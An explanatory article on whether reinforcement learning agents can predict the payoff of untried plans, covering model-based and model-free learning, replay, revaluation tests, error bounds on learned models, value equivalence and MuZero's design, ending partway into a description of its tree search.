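# Can reinforcement learning agents predict the payoff of plans they have never tried, using only a learned or implicit model of the world?

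## What it means to predict the payoff of an untried plan

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, rather than being told how to act. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, which lets agents handle complex inputs such as the pixels of a video game.

An agent may favour a plan because the plan has paid off before and training strengthened the tendency to follow it. It may also favour a plan it has never tried, because it has predicted the payoff from what it learned about the world. An agent that can make such predictions can choose a plan the first time it becomes possible, with no earlier instance in its training record, whereas an agent that learns only from past payoffs must happen to try a plan before it can prefer it. An agent can clearly predict the payoff of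 an untried plan if it has an exact simulator of its world. It is much less clear whether it can when it has only its own experience to learn from.

### The basic vocabulary

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some *state*, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of chess pieces. The agent takes an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*, and the world moves to a new state. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved.

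The Markov assumption, which Daw calls crucial in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, is that past states and actions affect the future only through the current state. If it holds, a fact about what happens in a room stays true however the agent got there, so the agent can safely combine facts from separate occasions into one plan. If a box in the room opens only for someone with a key, and the agent cannot observe whether it has one, combining facts this way can produce a faulty plan.

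A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The *payoff* of a plan, which the literature calls the return, is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

payoff = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81 hundredths. The *value* of a state is the payoff an agent can expect from there onwards. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write the value under the best possible policy as a recursion:

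V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, P is the dynamics, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

Two families of methods estimate these values. *Model-based* learning estimates P and R, which each describe a single step, and computes values from them. *Model-free* learning stores values, or a policy, and adjusts them as rewards come in, without ever representing P.

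An agent can use a model at the moment of decision through *tree search* or *model predictive control*. In tree search, the agent starts at the current state, follows the branching possibilities forward and adds up the rewards along each branch. In model predictive control, it uses the model to score whole candidate sequences of actions, carries out the first part of the best one, observes the resulting state and plans again. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, distinguishes both methods from background planning, which uses the model only to train a policy that later acts without it.

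AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, shows what planning looks like when half the problem has gone away. Its programmers gave it the rules. When it considers a move in its search tree, the resulting position is exactly right, and so is the position ten moves further on. It therefore examines lines of play that no one has ever played, and nobody finds this mysterious. The learned part of the system suggests which moves to look at and estimates who is winning where the search stops. Hamrick makes the same point about Go: tree search became superhuman there with a known transition model to search in. An agent that has to learn the rules is worse off at every step of the tree. It has seen only samples of what actions do, its predictions carry errors, and it has no rule book to consult about a move it never made. (MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches in a model that it learned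 for itself.)

### Two rooms

A small example shows how the two kinds of learner differ. An agent stands in a hallway. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no reward and leads to a room with a box in it. Early in training, the agent went right a few times, but each episode timed out before it could do anything in the room. Later, the experimenter started it in the room, and it opened the box, which gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The agent has never gone right and then opened the box in the same episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

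The model-based agent holds two facts. Right, from the hallway, leads to the room and pays 0. Opening the box, in the room, pays 10. It composes them:

payoff of "right, then open" = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Left is worth 1, so it goes right.

A simple one-step value learner keeps one number for each action in each state, all starting at 0. After every step, it moves the number for the action just taken towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times the best number in the state it reached. When it went right, every number for the room was still 0, so "right" stayed at 0. Opening the box later raised the number for "open" to 10 but left "right" at 0, because the rule updates only the action just taken. The agent therefore still prefers left, and will until it happens to enter the room again.

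The learner in this example must have no look-ahead. If it could simulate one step before choosing, it would find that right leads to a room with a 10 in it and predict the payoff correctly. But if a corridor separated the hallway from the room, the correct payoff would be 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and one simulated step would reach only the corridor, whose stored value is still 0. Russek and colleagues gave the model-free learner in their simulated maze the same one-step look-ahead, and it still learned nothing about the paths to a newly placed reward.

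### Why replay blurs the line

Many deep value learners use *experience replay*, which means they store past steps and retrain on them between new ones. This changes the outcome of the example. Suppose the memory still holds an early step in which the agent went right from the hallway, received a reward of 0 and reached the room. After the agent has opened the box, it replays that step. The highest rating in the room is now 10, so the target for "right" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If each update closes half the gap to the target, the rating of "right" rises from 0 to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and continues towards 9. The first replay already lifts it above the rating of 1 for going left.

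The agent has taken no new steps in the world. By the usual definition it is model-free, because it has no network that predicts the next state. Yet it has combined two separate facts by using a stored step in place of a model. Russek and colleagues note that with enough such updates between real steps, replay can substitute for explicit planning, whether the samples come from a learned model or directly from memory. When time for replay is short or the situation is truly novel, they add, the method reverts to ordinary model-free learning. For large worlds, Daw calls the model-free/model-based distinction a false dichotomy, "or at least a fuzzy" one, since agents with models also store the results of past searches and reuse them.

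People may work this way too. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with 24 participants that tested whether replay between decisions links separate memories for later use.

Replay is still limited to steps that the agent has taken. If the agent had never gone right, replay would have nothing to connect. A learned model could at least guess the result from doors the agent had used elsewhere, though the guess might be poor.

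### Two unknowns and three degrees of novelty

The payoff of a plan depends on where the plan leads and how much that outcome is worth. Psychologists separated these long ago. In Daw's example, a rat that presses a lever to get cheese needs to represent both that pressing produces cheese and that cheese is worth having. The first corresponds to P and the second to R, and an error in either makes the prediction wrong. If the agent in the hallway wrongly believes that right leads outdoors, remembering the 10 accurately won't help it predict the payoff of going right.

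Some agents are given either the dynamics of a task or its reward function, and have to learn only the other. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) point out that the PETS family of methods learns the dynamics but assumes access to the true reward function. When such an agent plans well, that is evidence only about its ability to learn the dynamics.

"Untried" also covers several situations that differ considerably in difficulty. The easiest is a *new sequence*, which puts familiar steps in an order the agent has never followed, such as going right and then opening the box.

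A *new goal* changes the rewards but not how the world works. Suppose the box is now empty and pulling a lever beside it gives a reward of 5. The agent has to learn about the new reward, either from a description or by receiving it. Its knowledge of hallways and doors is still correct, so it can then compute a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for going right and pulling the lever. Any stored rating of 9 for going right is now out of date.

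With *new dynamics*, the world works differently than it did in training. Suppose the right-hand door now opens onto a cellar. An agent that combines its old facts without error will still predict a payoff of 9, but the true payoff may be 0. If it has seen the door's new behaviour once, it can correct that one fact and recompute. If it hasn't, only knowledge more general than "this door leads to that room" can help, and it is far from clear that agents acquire any.

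These categories aren't sharply divided. In a reasonably large world, almost every state is new in some detail, so "familiar" has to mean something like "within the range of what the agent has seen". A long sequence of familiar steps can also lead the agent to a quite unfamiliar state.

### A testable meaning for "from first principles"

An agent predicts a plan's payoff from first principles, in a sense that can be tested, if it builds the prediction from its knowledge of steps and rewards and not from reinforcement of that plan. The literal sense is too strict, because the agent's knowledge of single steps itself comes from experience.

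An experimenter can test for this ability by letting an agent learn the parts of a plan separately, making sure it has never carried out the whole plan, and observing its first choice before any further training. Russek and colleagues stress that model-based and model-free learners differ in kind on such a test, not just in how fast they learn. After encountering a change in one place, a model-based learner can choose correctly in distant places without retraining, while a model-free learner generally can't until it has traveled from the test state to the change.

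Neural networks generalise, so an agent might rate an untried plan highly because it resembles plans that earned high rewards. In a good test, resemblance to past successes favours the wrong choice. The agent's choice also shows only how it ranks the plans. In the two-room example, any prediction above 1 makes the agent go right, whether it is 2 or 400. Measuring the prediction's accuracy requires reading the number out of the agent and comparing it with the plan's actual payoff.

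### Tests from animal research

Psychologists faced the same problem with rats, because nobody can observe a rat's predictions directly. In *latent learning* experiments, the animal explores a maze before it contains any reward. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik let one group of rats wander a maze without food for ten days, then put food at the end on the eleventh. By the next day, these rats did as well as rats that had found food there from the start. They had evidently learned the layout without reinforcement.

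Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, reproduced the effect in a deep reinforcement learning agent. The agent explored for 50 trials without reward, then had 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. It learned the task faster than agents for which the reward was available from the first trial. This is fairly weak evidence of prediction, because faster learning doesn't show that the agent's first choice was correct. An agent might learn faster simply because exploration had given it better internal features to learn with. Also, in the version with the largest benefit, the exploration trials ended when the agent reached the future goal, and Menezes and colleagues observe that this alone biased the agent slightly towards that location.

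Russek and colleagues simulated the stricter form of the test. Their agent first explores a maze without reward. The experimenter then repeatedly places it on one square and rewards it there, so it never experiences a path leading to the reward. The test measures its first choice from the usual starting point. The two-room example has the same structure. An agent that passes has connected a route to a reward that it never reached by that route.

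*Reward revaluation* changes the value of the outcome of a plan that an animal already follows. For example, after a rat learns to press a lever for food, experimenters make the food undesirable to it. If the rat was pressing because it expected the food, it should now stop. Daw reports that rats do stop in some conditions, but that overtrained rats keep pressing, as if by habit. In a machine, an immediate change of behaviour would show that the agent connects its early actions with the current value of their distant results. Persistence would suggest a stored preference, though the agent may also know what its actions lead to and what that result is now worth, but fail to combine the two.

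*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests people on both changed rewards and changed dynamics. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again, starting from the second picture. In one condition, the rewards have switched places. In the other, the third pictures have switched places, and each keeps its old reward. Finally, participants say which first picture they would rather start from, although they have not seen either one since the change.

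Testing agents on both changed rewards and changed dynamics is useful because some learners pass one test and fail the other. The *successor representation* is a stored table of how often, with discounting, the agent expects to visit each future state if it behaves as usual. The agent computes values by multiplying those expected visits by the current rewards and adding up the results. When a reward changes, the values change at once, with no search and no model of single steps. But when a passage closes, the table becomes wrong along the whole route leading there, and the agent can correct it only by making new trips. In simulations by Russek and colleagues, such a learner passed the latent learning task but failed the detour task, walking straight up to the new barrier. Success after a reward change therefore does not show that an agent could cope with changed dynamics, or even that it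 represents single steps.

### The same test for machines

van Seijen and colleagues turned revaluation into a standard test for artificial agents. The agent learns a world with two exits, one paying 4 and the other 2. The larger payment then falls to 1, and for a while the agent starts only from a small zone around that exit, which it cannot leave except by ending the episode. Afterwards the experimenters put it in the middle and see which exit it heads for. Everything it learned in the open part of the world points to the wrong exit, so resemblance to past successes is no help.

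In a simple gridworld, a planner with a learned one-step model switched to the better exit immediately. Its *regret*, a measure of how much more training an agent needs before it reliably takes the better exit, was exactly zero, even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold. Two standard model-free learners, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of about 14,900 and 39,500 steps. More surprisingly, a model that predicts two steps at once had a regret of about 24,900, compared with 1,700 for a one-step model with the same modest planning routine. Where the agent will be in two steps depends on what it does in between, and the two-step model's predictions still reflected the agent's old habit of heading for the first exit. MuZero's regret, measured on a different task, was also above zero.

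An agent with a learned model can still fail this test. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) reports a cleaner version of it, in which PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of the world from images, controlled a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Both failed, partly because of replay, which had helped the learner in the two-room example but here repeated outdated rewards. As long as the memory held experience from before the change, DreamerV2's model kept predicting too high a reward at the devalued target. Emptying the memory corrected that prediction, but the network then forgot the rewards everywhere else.

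The failure seems to come more from how the agent manages old data than from an inability to combine what it has learned to predict the payoff of new plans. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a replay buffer that discards old samples only when they are close to new ones, which removes outdated rewards while keeping data about the rest of the environment. With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted to a local change in reward.

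## How much error in a model spoils a plan, in theory

The model-based agent in the two-room example predicted a payoff of 9 because both of its facts were right. A learned model is rarely exact, and a long plan relies on it at every step. Theorists have asked how much a small error in the model can distort the predicted payoff. The standard answer is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on efficient exploration.

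### The simulation lemma

The lemma depends on how wrong the model is about a single step, which is usually measured by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If going right leads to the room with probability 0.9 and back to the hallway with probability 0.1, but the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. Let d be the largest such distance for any action in any state. Assume that the model has the rewards right and that every reward lies between 0 and a maximum, R_max.

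Now take any policy. Let V(s) be its true payoff from state s and V̂(s) the payoff that the model predicts. Both follow the recursion for values, without the "max" because the policy already fixes the actions:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V(s′) then splits the difference into two parts:

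V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The part with P − P̂ is the damage from this one step. The model has moved at most d of the probability from some next states to others. No state is worth less than 0 or more than R_max / (1 − γ), which is the payoff from collecting R_max forever, so this changes the expected value by at most d × R_max / (1 − γ). The remaining part is an average of the errors at the next states, and an average can't exceed the largest error anywhere. Call that largest error E. Then:

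E ≤ γ d R_max / (1 − γ) + γE

Moving γE to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

E ≤ γ d R_max / (1 − γ)²

The *effective horizon*, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the payoff. It is 10 when the discount γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. It appears twice in the bound because the model can be wrong at every step, and each error can lose the reward from all the steps that follow.

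Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write the same bound with a 2 in the denominator because they measure error as the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which equals 2d. Their version also allows for errors in the reward. If each predicted reward is off by at most e, the bound grows by e / (1 − γ), which has only one factor of the horizon. Over long horizons, an error in the dynamics can therefore do far more harm than an equal error in the rewards.

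Suppose the model misplaces at most one hundredth of the probability (d = 0.01). With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the error is 0.9 R_max out of a possible 10 R_max, which is tolerable. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99 R_max out of a possible 100 R_max, so the bound rules out almost no error.

The lemma overstates the danger, however. Its recursion charges the model for a fresh d of misplaced probability at every step, as if all the probability were still available to misplace. By that accounting, a model with d = 0.01 could have misplaced everything after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and the predicted distributions. At least 1 − d of it survives each step, so after 100 steps the two still share at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With correct rewards, their bound is:

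E ≤ R_max × [ 1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − d)) ]

The table compares the two bounds for d = 0.01, in units of R_max.

| Discount γ | Largest possible payoff | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original bound is ten times the largest possible payoff, so it is uninformative. The newer bound can't be improved, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In their case, an agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly gives the agent a probability d, at each step, of moving permanently to a state with no reward. At a discount of 0.99 and d = 0.01, the true payoff is 100 and the predicted one is about 50, so an error of one percent per step, always in the same direction, halves the prediction.

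Few environments are this unfavorable. In many, a wrongly predicted next state has about the same value as the right one, or errors in opposite directions cancel.

The lemma also requires d to be small everywhere, which learning does not readily ensure. A network with a small average error on its training data can still be badly wrong about what happens when the agent opens a door it has never opened. The guarantee therefore suits a new sequence of familiar steps. It also applies to a new goal if the agent knows the new rewards, because d depends only on the dynamics. If the dynamics change, d must be measured against the new dynamics and may be close to 1.

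### From wrong payoffs to wrong choices

A wrong prediction does no harm if the agent still picks the best plan. Suppose the right-hand door in the hallway now tends to stick. The model predicts a 0.8 probability of reaching the room, but the true probability is 0.1, and a failed attempt ends the episode with no reward.

predicted payoff of "right, then open" = 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2

true payoff of "right, then open" = 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9

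Going left still has a certain payoff of 1, so the agent gives up the better option when it goes right. Its prediction is off by 6.3, which is the discount (0.9) times the misplaced probability (0.7) times the value of the room (10).

The size of a model's error is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose wrongly. Going right is better whenever the probability of reaching the room exceeds 1/9. If the true probability were 0.5, the same model would be off by 0.3, but the agent would still choose correctly. If the model estimated 0.12 and the true probability were 0.1, the model would be off by only 0.02, but the agent would choose wrongly. The size of the error is also a poor guide to how much a wrong choice loses. In the original example, the agent mispredicts the payoff by 6.3 but loses only 0.1.

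Searching for the best plan tends to make model error more harmful. Suppose there are ten sticking doors instead of one, each with a true 0.1 probability of opening, and the model's estimates scatter above and below 0.1. If an agent evaluated one door at random, its estimate would be too high about as often as too low. But an agent searching for the best door picks the one with the highest estimate, which is the one the model overestimates most. The more plans it compares, the larger that overestimate is likely to be.

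The damage still has a limit. Suppose the model predicts every policy's payoff to within E. It may then underestimate the best policy by up to E and overestimate the policy the agent picks by up to E. The agent picked that policy because its predicted payoff was at least as high as the best policy's, so its real payoff is at most 2E lower. Lobel and Parr use this argument to bound the loss from planning at twice the error in predicting a fixed policy's payoff.

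*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar argument to show why an agent may do better by planning less thoroughly. If the agent considers only a restricted set of policies, its loss has two sources. The first is the gap between the best policy in the set and the best policy overall, which shrinks as the set grows. The second is twice the largest prediction error for any policy in the set, which can only grow as policies are added, because the model's prediction for a new policy may be worse than for any already in the set.

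One way to restrict the set is to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one, so that the agent gives less weight to the distant future, where the model's errors accumulate. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that did this on random worlds with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, and the agent learned each model from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. Intermediate planning discount factors gave the best results, and the best value rose with more data. Planning with policies that sometimes act at random, which are harder to tailor to the model's mistakes, produced the same pattern.

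The experiment also shows that look-ahead can help much sooner than the theory suggests. For these worlds, the theoretical bound on the loss was lowest with no look-ahead until the agent had about 50,000 samples of each transition. In practice, some look-ahead helped after a few hundred steps of experience in total. The bound is pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst world that fits its assumptions, and the loss in a typical world is much smaller.

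### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* occurs when an agent chooses a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Because the agent maximises predicted payoff, and a model error can raise that prediction as much as a real opportunity can, this can happen without the agent detecting the error or seeking it out.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this idea in terms of rankings. A model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains a policy A that has a higher payoff than another policy B in the real world but a lower payoff in the model. The sticking door is an example, because left has the higher real payoff (1 against 0.9) but right has the higher payoff in the model (7.2 against 1).

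The main theorem is that a model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with all slight variations of it. This includes the set of all policies that may act at random and the set of policies that come within some margin of the best payoff. The only exceptions are models in which every policy earns the same payoff and models that rank all policies in exactly the true order.

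The proof works by adjusting the probabilities in a policy that can act at random, such as how often it goes right in the hallway. At any setting of these probabilities, one direction of change raises the real payoff fastest and one raises the predicted payoff fastest. If the two directions differ, some adjustment raises one payoff while lowering the other. A small step along that adjustment and a small step against it give two policies, one with the higher real payoff and the other with the higher predicted payoff.

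The only exception is when the two directions coincide at every setting. The payoff is a ratio of polynomials in the dial settings, so if the directions coincide throughout one small region, they coincide everywhere. The model then ranks all policies correctly, a case the theorem excludes.

A model can be exploitable in this sense and still lead an agent to the best plan. In the version of the sticking door where the true value is 0.5 and the model's is 0.8, the best plan is to go right and always open the box. It ranks first both in reality, with a payoff of 4.5, and in the model, with 7.2. Another policy goes right but opens the box only one time in five, and otherwise leaves with nothing. Its true payoff of 0.9 is slightly worse than going left, but its predicted payoff of 1.44 is slightly better. The model is therefore exploitable by the definition, yet an agent that picks the top-ranked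 plan loses nothing, because it never has to choose between these two. The theorem shows that some pair of policies is misranked, but not that the pair includes the plan the agent would choose or that the misranking reduces the payoff much. If two policies are both within a small margin of the best real payoff, an agent that confuses them can lose no more than that margin.

The theorem also does not cover agents that compare a finite list of plans, as in model predictive control with a limited set of actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no general guarantee of safety for such lists, but its counterexample is harmless. Every possible model of the task ranks its three policies in the correct order, so no model can be both imperfect in its ranking and safe.

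### A safe horizon

To separate grave misrankings from slight ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a relaxed notion. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies for which the real payoffs differ by more than ε in one direction and the predicted payoffs differ by more than ε in the other. With rewards between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon 1 / (1 − γ) is at most:

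H(ε, d) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/d ) ] / 2

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If the model's estimates put one policy ahead by more than ε when the other is actually better by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. The safe horizon is where the bound on the error reaches ε.

For d = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the formula gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, or a discount of about 0.91. To keep the same tolerance over 100 steps, the model can misplace at most about one ten-thousandth of the probability at any step. Roughly, a horizon is safe if it is shorter than √(ε/d), so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

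A model may still be harmless beyond the safe horizon. The formula is exact only in the sense that, for any longer horizon, the guarantee fails for some world and some model with error d.

The relaxed definition also has a weakness, because it requires both differences to be large. Suppose the reward for going left were 7 instead of 1, and the door had its original probabilities of 0.8 in the model and 0.1 in truth. The model would predict 7.2 for going right and 7 for going left, so the agent would go right and lose 6.1. With ε = 0.5, this pair would not count as exploitation, because the predicted difference is only 0.2. Staying within the safe horizon does protect an agent, because every prediction there is within ε of the truth, so the loss from planning is at most 2ε.

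These results don't show how often learned models misrank the plans that matter, which only measurements on MuZero and similar agents can settle. They also don't cover remedies such as penalising plans that lead to states where the model is uncertain.

### Models that need only get the values right

The simulation lemma counts all misplaced probability equally, but a model can be wrong without affecting predicted payoffs. Suppose that going right really leads half the time to a room with a box worth 10 and half the time to an empty closet. A model predicts that it always leads to a storeroom, which is elsewhere in the building and holds a box worth 5. The model gives no probability to either place the agent can actually reach, so its total variation distance for this step is 1, the largest possible. Yet it correctly predicts that the payoff of going right and opening whatever box is there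 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turned this observation into a definition. Given a function v that assigns a number to every state, a policy's *Bellman update* of v replaces the number at each state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the world, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the world for every policy and function in those sets.

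The choice of sets matters because a model can be exactly right about the policies it was fitted to and wrong about another policy in the same world. In the storeroom example, the model is right about policies that open every box. A policy that opens boxes worth 10 and ignores boxes worth 5 still has a true payoff of 4.5 for going right, because it finds the box worth 10 half the time. In the model, that policy always arrives in the storeroom, ignores the box worth 5 and gets nothing.

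*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) considers repeating the update without end, so that v settles at the policy's actual payoff from each state. A model is *properly* value equivalent for a set of policies if it assigns each of them its true payoff. The guarantee for planning requires this to hold for all deterministic policies, which pick one fixed action in each state. The best policy in the model is then also the best in the world, because some deterministic policy is always optimal in a world of this kind, and a model that gives every deterministic policy its true payoff ranks them correctly. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) adds that these models form the largest class of value-equivalent models for which the guarantee holds.

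The storeroom model happens to support the right choice without meeting this condition, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for any particular model. It is still hard to meet for an agent that learns from experience. A world with ten states and two actions has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the guarantee covers an untried policy only if the model is also right about that policy. The agent's data come from its *behaviour policy*, the policy it followed while collecting them. Fitting a model's values to those data does not ensure that the model is right about policies that behave differently. MuZero trains its model on an objective of this type, and *Deciding What to Model* credits MuZero's success to that objective.

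Value equivalence also ties the model to one set of rewards. If someone empties the storeroom, the predicted payoff of going right falls to 0, although the true payoff is still 4.5. To stay accurate under any change of goal, the model must give the correct expected value for every function v, so it must contain the true dynamics. For example, if v is 1 in the room and 0 everywhere else, its expected value after going right is the probability of reaching the room. A model that matches the world on every such function has every transition probability right.

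### Competence at many goals requires a model

An agent can't entirely avoid these problems by doing without an explicit model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at enough different goals, its policy contains an accurate model of the environment's dynamics, whatever its architecture and however it was trained.

The agent acts in a world with finitely many states and at least two actions. The world's dynamics never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the full state. The agent receives a goal along with its observations and picks actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then at the next step turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. The agent counts as competent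 if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. Suppose we want to know how likely the sticking door is to open, in a version of the world where the agent can return to the hallway and try again. The agent's goal is to try the door 100 times and have it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent can't influence the door, so it can only commit to the more likely result. Cifuentes (2026) restates the proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and ties each half of the goal to a different first action, so the first action reveals which result the agent has committed to.

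If the door opens one time in ten, an ideal agent betting on the number of openings in 100 tries chooses "more than 2" when r = 2 and "at most 30" when r = 30. Its choice switches at around r = 10, and dividing that by 100 gives an estimate of 0.1. A single choice shows only how the agent ranks two plans, but repeating the choice with different values of r recovers the probability behind the ranking. The procedure needs only the agent's policy, not the network's internals.

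For an imperfect agent the switch is less sharp. If p is the true probability of a transition, the theorem bounds the error of the estimate by:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability p = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 100, the model's error is at most about 0.075. At depth 10,000 it is at most about 0.0075. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the standard for deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If p = 0.01, the bound at depth 100 and the same failure rate is about 0.015, which is larger than p, so the agent may know nothing about that transition.

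The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach with its very next action, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the goal, not the probability that it will. If moving right is the best way into the room, the agent moves right whether the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.2. The probabilities start to matter when the agent has to choose between plans of several steps.

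They also tested the procedure on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents, trained on experience from a random policy, violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents handled deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, though a world of 20 states is very small.

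The theorem is weaker on untried plans than its title suggests. It assumes that an agent is competent and infers that it has a model, which leaves open whether any training method produces that competence. The proof requires success only at a small family of either-or goals, so in principle an agent could have practised every one of them. An outside procedure could then recover the dynamics from the agent's policy, even if the agent never used them to work out the payoff of anything new. Richens and colleagues say plainly that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

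Cifuentes removes several of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that act at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This proof needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of every goal achieves at least half the best possible success and reveals nothing. For deterministic agents, simpler goals also suffice, comparing the door opening several times in a row with it staying shut several times in a row. If an ideal agent would rather bet on the door staying shut 21 times in a row than on it opening once, but would rather bet on it opening once than on it staying shut 22 times in a row, the door's probability of opening must lie between about 0.099 and 0.103.

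The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe the state, because the goals have no deadline. Once the agent has committed to one half of the goal, wandering at random is an optimal way to carry it out. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if taking longer were penalized. Ordinary payoffs are discounted, which penalizes delay, so the extension may not apply to them.

The model that the theorem guarantees also describes only the world as it is now. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. An agent can pursue every goal involving them optimally without knowing which one triggers the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But if someone disconnects the light, the siren will stop working only if the light is what triggers it. Richens and colleagues conclude from examples with this structure that adapting to changed environments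 requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

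## Measuring predicted against actual payoff in MuZero and similar agents

MuZero learns the model it searches in, so researchers can compare the payoffs it predicts for plans with the payoffs those plans actually produce. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained MuZero without giving it the rules of any game. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, played Go slightly better, and set a record at the time on a collection of 57 Atari video games. These results don't show whether its model is right about untried plans, because an agent can score this well while staying close to plans that have already worked.

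### How MuZero predicts a payoff

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks that train together. The *representation network* h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The *dynamics network* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward for that action and the next hidden state. The *prediction network* f takes a hidden state and estimates its value. It also produces a *policy prior*, which gives each action a probability based on how often past searches favoured it in similar positions. In symbols:

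s₀ = h(recent observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

To score a plan of k actions, the agent encodes the present situation once and feeds the actions through the dynamics network one after another. It then adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the last hidden state, all discounted:

predicted payoff = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏvₖ

For "right, then open" in the two-room example, the dynamics network should predict a reward of 0 and then 10. The hidden state between the two steps does not have to resemble the room, because MuZero's objective is a form of value equivalence, which requires only that the predicted numbers, such as these rewards, be correct.

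During training, the program picks a moment in a recorded game, feeds the dynamics network the actions the agent took over the next five steps, and computes three losses at each step. The *reward loss* compares the predicted reward with the one the agent received. The *value loss* compares the predicted value with what followed, which in board games is the final result and in Atari is the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the payoff after them. The *policy loss* compares the prior with the share of the search's simulations that went to each action. Training minimises the sum of the three losses plus a small penalty on large network weights.

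The reward predictor therefore learns only from rewards the agent has observed. If the agent has never opened a box, no training example contains the reward of 10, so no loss corrects the dynamics network's prediction for opening one. The network can only extrapolate to untried actions from those the agent did take. The hidden states have the same limitation, because they are trained only on action sequences from real play.

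### How the search decides what to examine

MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by running many short simulations. In each simulation, the program starts from the present state and, at every node, follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)) × [ 1.25 + log((N + 19,653) / 19,652) ]

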